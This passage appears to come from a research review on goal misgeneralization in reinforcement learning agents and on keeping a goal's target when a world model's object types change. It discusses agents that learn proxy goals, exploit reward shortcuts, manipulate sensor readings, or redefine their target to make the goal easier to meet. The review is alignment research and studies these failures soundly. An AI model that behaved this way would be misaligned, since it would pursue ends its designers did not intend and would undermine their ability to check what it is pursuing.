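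### A preference for one colour channel

The gem result suggests that the agent had learned to pursue yellow things. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes. They found that shrinking the images for the network had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze, 5 by 5 cells, with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours.

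Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent in 1,000 mazes with two objects. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for a random agent. Agents sometimes stepped on one object on the way to the other, which happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore counted 80% as a full preference.

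Most agents went for the yellow gem over a red line, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

The likely explanation is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear in these grids as follows:

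| Grid | Yellow line | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | visible | visible | invisible | visible |
| Green | visible | invisible | visible | visible |
| Blue | invisible | invisible | invisible | invisible |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. The same agent should choose a green line over a red one, while an agent that uses the red grid should choose the red line.

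Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds to check this. Roughly equal numbers preferred the red line and the green line, and many had no strong preference. The agents' choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in their choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour channel therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape too.

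Some behaviours were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 500 produces such an agent, a batch of 100 runs has an 82% chance of containing none.

The designer rewarded these agents for reaching a yellow line, but many of them seem to have learned to detect brightness in one colour channel. Brightness is a property of pixels, so such an agent may not represent the line as an object. The question of whether it pursues lines or yellow things has no correct answer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything richer.

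### Consistent choices among unfamiliar objects

Later experiments found the opposite preference, with shape usually mattering more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in succession, then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects (six shapes in four colours). The result may differ from that of the 2022 experiment partly because the agents saw larger images of smaller mazes, which made shapes easier to see.

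To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agents' more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time, although nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between two unfamiliar objects.

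The scores also depended on earlier training. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued the second target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Two agents whose last round of training was identical can therefore pursue different things. Such scores help predict what an agent will do, but they do not show which part of the agent is responsible.

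### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The maze agents chose actions from pixels. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced SCoBots, the agents that later held up best in the HackAtari tests. SCoBots choose actions in three steps:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their attributes, such as position and size. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list from the game's memory.
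2. Fixed functions compute further quantities, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree uses these numbers to choose an action. The tree is a copy of a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

SCoBots do not predict the next state, so they have a structured policy but no world model.

The researchers found from the tree for Pong that the agent positioned its paddle by its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. In random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

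Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle, which continued to play.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot trained without the opponent in its object list | 17.5 | still able to play |

Random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong. The repair removed the opponent from the list, which also removed every distance involving the opponent. This did not hurt the agent's performance in the ordinary game because the agent could win with steep shots that the opponent rarely reaches. In a game where the opponent's position matters, the same repair would remove information the agent needs.

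Describing the game as objects made the error easy to find and correct, but did not prevent it. The error did not show up in the ordinary scores. For the pixel-based agent, Delfosse and colleagues had produced importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a decision. These highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing properly.

Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but it does not fit Langosco's definition neatly, because the agents did not competently pursue a different goal when the opponent was hidden. They may have had the right goal, returning the ball, but a bad method of locating it.

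Hiding an object also removes an input, which could disrupt an agent for other reasons. Blüml and colleagues used a version of the game in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. A pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15, while that of a PPO agent that saw images with everything except the objects blanked out fell only from 18 to 12. But the score of IMPALA, which uses ordinary images and a different network, fell only from 9 to 6. Removing the background can therefore help, but an agent can also avoid most of the loss with the background left in.

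### A reward for punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, another Atari game in the SCoBots experiments, the reward itself is the problem, because punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing to the joey. An agent that stays there punching monkeys is following its reward, whereas the CoinRun agent failed even though its reward was correct. SCoBots averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level.

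Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. The new agents averaged 4,050 points and completed the level. However, the published code rewards the player for moving upwards, left on even-numbered platforms, and right on odd-numbered ones. It does not use the joey's position. If the joey were somewhere else, this reward would guide the agent to the wrong place, much as "move right" did in CoinRun.

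### Looking for the cheese inside a network

An ordinary network has no labelled parts, so researchers have to find the relevant ones. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco's maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner.

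The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point. Always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so seeing cheese nearby seems to make the agent more likely to go there. The agent's goal therefore depends partly on the maze.

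About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. To test their effect, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision point 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

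Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to another part of the maze. Some places were much harder to send it to, especially those far from the path to the corner. To measure control, the researchers averaged the probability of the actions that lead directly to each chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

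So an agent can have a usable representation of a goal object without an architecture built around objects. Finding this representation took much more work than reading a decision tree, and it gave only partial control of the agent. The replacement test moved the cheese without swapping it for anything else, so it could not distinguish a channel that tracks cheese from one that tracks a patch of the same colour. The maze experiments with lines and gems show that this distinction can matter a lot. Researchers have since extended this kind of analysis to planning, for example in a network that plays Sokoban (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025).

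### What a world model adds

An agent that plans also has a world model to inspect, but an object-based world model can contain the same kind of shortcut as a policy. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, built a program that extracts equations for the movement of objects from a game's memory. From about 8,000 steps of Pong, it correctly identified the variables for the ball's speed. But it also produced a false rule that the opponent's paddle always moves at the ball's vertical speed. In fact, the paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The false rule was simpler and nearly always fitted the data.

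Because the rule is an explicit equation, people can test it by changing the ball's speed and watching the paddle. Dillies and colleagues made these changes by hand and plan to automate them. They did not train an agent with the model, so it is unknown whether the error would have affected play.

Good play does not guarantee a good world model either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that had trained partly on simulated experience and played about as well as their developers had reported. The researchers froze each agent's world model and had a separate, competent Pong policy play inside it. The simulations contained obvious errors in whether the ball was visible, how it moved and how the game responded to actions. The researchers used only one training run per agent and judged the simulations by eye, and the outside policy may have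 reached situations that the original agent avoided. Still, if the ball disappears from a model's simulations when it shouldn't, those simulations are poor evidence about what the agent relies on in the real game.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a more accurate transition model can make a wrong goal more harmful. They consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model and uses a separate learned reward model to evaluate the predicted states. A better transition model makes the agent more competent, including at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward model has a systematic error.

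Suppose a warehouse agent's reward model assigns high reward to any brown object in the loading bay, and the nearest one is a dust sheet that protects a machine. The agent might drag the sheet away in 2 of 10 attempts with a poor transition model and in 9 of 10 with a good one. The reward model is equally wrong in both cases, but the agent with the good transition model uncovers the machine far more often.

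This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies to object-based models because their main purpose is to improve predictions in new situations. Object types could also improve the reward model, for example by making "crate" easier to learn than "brown". But a typed model that includes colour as an attribute can represent both, and if every crate in training is brown, the training data does not distinguish between them.

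### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments compared agents with and without typed world models on a task where training leaves the goal ambiguous. Kansky and colleagues' brick-colour test came closest, but they placed the −1 bricks at random in training, which ruled out position as a rival goal.

A direct test could reward agents for reaching a brown crate that always stands by the north wall. At least three goals would then earn the same reward in training: reach a crate, reach something brown, or reach whatever is by the north wall. New scenes with two objects would separate them:

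| Test scene | "Crate" | "Brown" | "By the north wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue crate and brown barrel, both in the south | crate | barrel | neither |
| Blue crate in the south, blue barrel in the north | crate | neither | barrel |
| Brown barrel in the south, blue barrel in the north | neither | brown barrel | blue barrel |

The agents should have the same planner, training scenes and rewards, and differ only in their world models. One model could be unstructured, one could use slots without types, and one could use named types. All the agents would have to learn the goal from reward values, because giving one of them the reward formula would remove the ambiguity about its goal.

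*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls scenes of this kind "distinguishing levels" and adds two checks. The researchers confirmed that their agents still did well in levels where the true goal and the stand-in agree. In the distinguishing levels, they also measured how well the agents achieved the stand-in goal, which they had not used in training. If an agent does badly on the true goal, a high score on the stand-in shows that it has the wrong goal, while a low score may mean only that it can't find its way around the level.

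These scores would show whether types lead agents to the right goal more often. Investigators would need a separate measurement to find out whether types make the goal easier to identify. Before the test, they could examine each agent's internals and predict which object it will approach. They could then change that object's type from "crate" to "barrel" inside the model, without changing the scene, and check whether the agent turns away. Typed agents might pursue the wrong goal as often as the others and still be much easier to predict and correct.

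The test would also require training about 1,500 agents with each kind of world model to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs. If each run took 40 minutes, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, that would be 1,000 hours of GPU time for each kind.

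## Keeping a goal's target when the world model changes

Designers may have established that a warehouse agent's goal is about crates, but the object types in its world model can change as the agent keeps learning. When they do, the goal needs a new definition, because the designers wrote the old one before the new types existed.

Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal assigns values to states or objects in one ontology and the agent comes to believe in another, in which those values may have no clear meaning. One example in his *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects.

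A goal that referred only to sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent could manipulate the readings instead of changing the world, as with the photograph of the full loading bay.

### Mapping the new model onto the old one

De Blanc's alternative is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. Suppose U gives the value of each old state, and a function φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them. A second function, φ⁻¹, translates from old to new, though it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

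A good pair of functions should let each model stand in for the other. To test this, take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

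T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of sensor readings in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), added up over all states. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. (The printed formula has an extra translation in the two sensor terms, which makes the dimensions inconsistent. This version follows the paper's explanation.)

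In the paper's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of a simple search. The last column adds a second goal, which de Blanc did not test.

| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
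|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as most people would expect, but this is an easy case because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. Old square 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions fit different squares, and the mapping favors the one next to the right end without any evidence about which one the designers meant.

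The mapping also predicts poorly in the middle. Moving right from new square 3 takes the agent to square 4, but translating to the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and only if the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it would take too much computation for large models. The search also found several local optima, so a different run could produce a different goal. By design, the method does not use people's labels for states, so it can't distinguish two types that look and behave alike, even if the designers value only one of them.

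### Diamonds and nuclei

The best-known example of the problem is an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a web page written largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's model, every atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms bound to it, and carbon is type 6. The goal is then a short formula that counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects.

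The real world contains nuclei and electrons, so no accurate model of it has carbon atoms as basic objects. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus surrounded by electrons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had proposed a formula for it, although de Blanc's mapping is arguably such a formula for very small models.

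To explain experiments on nuclei, an agent that can only consider worlds made of basic atoms would have to suppose that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent's formula would then count diamonds in the imagined world that contains the computer. The agent's predictions could be excellent even though its goal had nothing to do with the diamonds in front of it.

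An agent can have this problem without discovering new physics. A practical agent would describe an aeroplane in terms of wings for some purposes and atoms for others, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it learned anything new about matter. Such reorganizations are normal for an agent with learned object types.

### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Arbital discusses several ways to keep the goal attached to diamond:

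- Restrict the agent to models that people can search. The page suggests a language of objects, causal relations and categories, in which "diamond" would probably appear as a category. But the model that predicts best might use this language to simulate some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside the simulation.
- Describe the target by its structure and repeat the search whenever the model changes. For carbon, the description might be six of one particle near six of a second and six of a third, with bonds to four similar groups. Someone has to guess in advance how a future model will represent these parts.
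- Define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. A picture has many causes, including the camera, so the agent still has to select the right one.
- Ask the programmers when the meaning is unclear. The agent must then identify the programmers in the new model, which could raise the same problem again.

Typed world models partly implement the first remedy, since they come with a list of types to search. A structural description can also rule out more than intended. The description of carbon requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14, which form the same chemical bonds. Arbital compares the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if everyone agrees on the facts about chimpanzee brains, people still have to decide how much those facts matter.

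A commenter on the page objected that much of the difficulty comes from the diamond example, which leads people to write the goal directly into a model. If an agent learned what "programmer" means from experience, the same learning process could update the meaning when the agent's model of physics changes. Language models strengthen the objection, because they learn "diamond" and "nucleus" from the same text and can explain how the two are related. The commenter still thought that getting agents to care about the outside world was a real problem.

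### Finer detail, merged types and empty types

These examples involve quite different changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that they need different solutions. Three of the cases matter most for typed models:

| Change | Example | What could carry the goal over |
|---|---|---|
| The new model has finer detail | Temperature becomes the average motion of molecules | A rule that links the old term to the new one |
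| Several new types do the work of one old type | Different gene combinations produce blue eyes | A rule that merges them for the purposes of the goal |
| Nothing corresponds to the old type | Witches as the cause of disease | The purpose behind the goal, if anyone recorded it |

Philosophers of science call the linking rule in the first row a bridge law. The agent can use it to replace "temperature" wherever the goal mentions it. Some changes of theory may have no such rule. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in arguing that "mass" has different meanings in Newton's and Einstein's physics, with no logical relation between them. This view seems too pessimistic for most practical goals, since both theories make almost the same predictions about a crate.

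The second row needs a list of alternatives, and the agent may not know that its list is incomplete. If it has found only one gene combination that produces blue eyes, it will overlook people whose blue eyes have another genetic cause. The agent can avoid this problem by observing the eyes. For a mental state such as pain, behaviour is less reliable evidence that two different brain states both count as pain.

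In the third row, an agent from the Middle Ages has the goal of removing witches, and its designers measure success by the level of disease. The agent eventually learns that removing supposed witches doesn't affect disease. If its target was disease, it can stop pursuing witches and look for bacteria. A target of witches, however, can't be translated into the new world model, as with the ghosts in Wentworth's example. Pärnpuu regards this as a fault in the original goal rather than a pure case of ontology change.

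### Ten gems, six rubies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent values gems and has ten. After it learns to test hardness, its model splits the gem type into rubies and glass, and the ten gems turn out to be six rubies and four pieces of glass. According to its records, the old model always classified rubies as gems, but classified only 40% of all the glass it encountered as gems and the rest as pebbles.

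One way to update the goal is to count only rubies, which gives 6. Another is to count everything of the kinds that the agent had accepted as gems, which gives 10. A mapping like de Blanc's could weight each piece of glass by its 0.4 chance of having counted as a gem, which gives 6 + 4 × 0.4 = 7.6. These totals lead to different choices when someone offers glass in exchange for a ruby:

| Updated goal | Value now | After trading one ruby for two pieces of glass | After trading one ruby for three pieces of glass |
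|---|---|---|---|
| Rubies only | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Rubies and glass equally | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Glass at 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.8 |

The first agent refuses both trades, the second accepts both, and the third accepts only the better offer.

Splitting the type improves the agent's predictions, because a steel file scratches glass but not rubies. But predictive accuracy gives no reason to choose one row of the table over another. All three agents use the same new model and assign the same probability to every scratch test, so further tests can't distinguish them. Evidence about the designers could, such as whether they sold the gems to a jeweller, for whom glass would be worthless, or used them as counters in a board game, where glass would work fine.

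The agent shouldn't choose the definition of its target that makes its goal easiest to achieve. For changes in an agent's surroundings, Pärnpuu suggests comparing how successful the agent is with the old and new models and keeping the better one. Pärnpuu acknowledges that this requires a measure of success that the change doesn't affect. Here the measure depends on which definition the agent chooses, so the comparison would always favor the most lenient one.

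Weighting by past classifications has a similar weakness if the agent keeps updating the records. The agent could raise the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 and its total from 7.6 to 8 by classifying more glass as gems, without acquiring anything. Arbital proposes treating the boundaries of valued categories as historical facts, which the agent's later actions cannot change.

### Natural latents

Some types may carry over to a new model better than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to reconstruct a latent variable. The two agents might be a person and an AI system, or the same agent before and after its model is revised.

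Call the latent variable Λ and let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common.
2. Redundancy: either observation is enough to determine Λ. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one of them, H(Λ | Xⱼ), is at most a small number of bits ε.

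The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading anywhere in the container, and once we know the temperature, knowing the exact positions of molecules in one corner barely helps us predict the positions of those in another.

The main theorem concerns two agents that assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. The first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's if and only if the first agent's latent is natural.

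Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each carry all the information in Λ, so they share this information. Any latent that explains everything they share must therefore contain it. Conversely, the second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since each satisfies mediation. A latent that can be recovered from X₁ and also from X₂ must be redundant.

Small errors in the two conditions cause only small errors in the result. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

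### Why types are candidates

Members of a type share parameters much as flips of one coin share a bias. Suppose a push moves any crate with the same unknown probability, whose true value is 0.9, and two groups of crates each receive 1,000 pushes. Given that probability, the results are independent, and each group gives an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Two models trained on different groups should therefore reach nearly the same value. Three pushes would be far too few, so a type with many instances is a better candidate than one with a handful.

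Even here, the fit is imperfect. The exact probability fails the redundancy condition because a batch of pushes isn't enough to determine it. Rounding it to the nearest 10% nearly always gives 90% for both groups, but makes mediation less accurate. If the first group moved 94% of the time, the second probably moved slightly more than 90% of the time too, and the rounded value omits this. Wentworth and Lorell had announced a general proof that a looser kind of latent can always be converted into this stricter kind. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, and a new proof followed about a year later. The flaw did not affect the theorems in the paper.

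Most goals about crates also depend on recognizing which objects are crates, and knowing how crates behave in general isn't enough for that. Whether an object is a crate can also be a natural latent, if its shape, weight and sound each reveal what it is and otherwise have little in common. On attributes, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* starts from the question of what makes a marker's redness and a car's redness the same thing. It proves a related theorem but doesn't apply it to that case.

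### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Agents usually change models because the new one predicts better, but the two models may still make the same predictions about part of the world. In the gem example, their predictions might match for colour and sparkle but differ for hardness. If "gem" is a natural latent over colour and sparkle, the new model can reconstruct the old type, including the glass that belonged to it, though the theorem does not establish that the designers wanted glass included.

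*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two agents can nearly agree in their predictions and still have very different natural latents. In its counterexample, two observations each consist of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the second observation copies the first, and the other is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each agent gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The divergence between their predictions is therefore only about 50 bits, but the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second agent's contains none.

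The post offers a partial fix. If the latents are constructed in a particular way, the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of their latents implies. A general bound also exists, but it gets worse as the number of observed variables grows. Some commenters doubted that the sensitivity is a fault, because one decisive experiment should sometimes change how a scientist divides up the world. That is reasonable for prediction, but for an agent with a fixed goal, it means that a small amount of evidence can remove the variable its goal refers to.

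Mediation can also fail when two groups of objects share a history. If two groups of crates arrived in the same damp lorry, both may be unusually hard to push, and the general properties of crates will not explain the similarity. A type may also be useful without being redundant in every small part. Nobody can recognize a dog from one atom, so the theory needs either large enough parts or a weaker redundancy condition.

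Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different minds form similar concepts: babies learn words from a few examples, neural networks contain representations that people can interpret, and researchers can sometimes merge separately trained networks. This evidence supports convergence in general, but it does not show that natural latents are the cause, or that the concepts agree in the unusual cases an agent might seek out. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the theory as a tool for the pointers problem, but designers who use it to find corresponding variables must still choose which of them the goal should use.

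### Revising one type at a time

Named types make some revisions easier to follow. If an agent divides crates into full and empty ones, it can keep its rules about doors, but it may need to revise its rules for how robots push crates and how belts carry them. In an unstructured network, further training can change any part of the representation.

Designers can also run the old and new models on the same recorded scenes and compare how they classify each object. Here is an invented result for 100 objects:

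| | New type: full crate | New type: empty crate | New type: pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old type: crate | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Old type: pallet | 0 | 2 | 58 |

"Crate" now most naturally means "full crate or empty crate". Three objects have switched between the crate and pallet categories, and a person can inspect them. This is much easier than comparing two unlabelled networks, but it assumes that both models track the same objects, which slots do not always do.

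Without such a comparison, a goal's target can change while its formula stays the same. Suppose the goal is the number of type-6 objects in the loading bay, and type 6 means "crate". If the bay holds three crates and five pallets, and the model merges the two types under number 6, the total rises from 3 to 8 although nothing has moved. If the bay instead holds ten crates and the model splits the type, keeping number 6 only for the six full crates, the total falls from 10 to 6. Either revision could leave predictions of movement as accurate as before, so checking accuracy would not reveal the change.

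A better check would be to recalculate the goal on stored scenes after every revision and ask a person about any differences. This works only if the stored scenes include the cases that matter. If pallets appear in the bay in 1% of scenes, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, in which case the merge would go unnoticed.

A learned model can also split a concept that people treat as one. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) shows that this can happen in language models when training text presents the same concept in distinct ways, such as the same facts in English and Swahili. A goal attached to one part of the split concept might miss cases that people would include.

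### Experiments on matching types

Pruthi, González and colleagues (2020), in *Structure Mapping for Transferability of Causal Models*, designed a method for matching objects to types an agent already knows. Their agent learns a grid game in which it has to collect every key before opening any locks. It then plays a version with the same rules but different colours. When an object does something unexpected, the agent looks for a known type whose rules would produce the observed movement and reward, and assigns the new colour to that type. The agent can therefore still treat a key as a key after its colour changes from green to another colour.

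Pruthi and colleagues showed that planning with the learned rules helped an agent learn the original game faster than a model-free agent alone. They had not finished evaluating the matching step. The method assumes that the rules stay the same, so it would handle a change of appearance but not a type that splits or disappears.

In AXIOM's recolouring test, the agent's score recovered as it learned new types, but the game kept supplying rewards, so the agent could relearn what to pursue. Zhou and colleagues' continual learning benchmark measures forgetting and the reuse of skills. Neither experiment tests whether a goal keeps the same target when a model splits or merges its types.

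Researchers could measure whether a goal keeps its target by defining the goal in terms of the old types and then letting the model learn from new scenes without reward. The scenes would force the model to split an old type, for example by introducing glass among the gems. The researchers would decide beforehand which objects should count toward the goal, then record which ones the agent collects. Comparing this agent with a control agent that has the same goal but a frozen model would show how many of the first agent's mistakes came from the model's revision.
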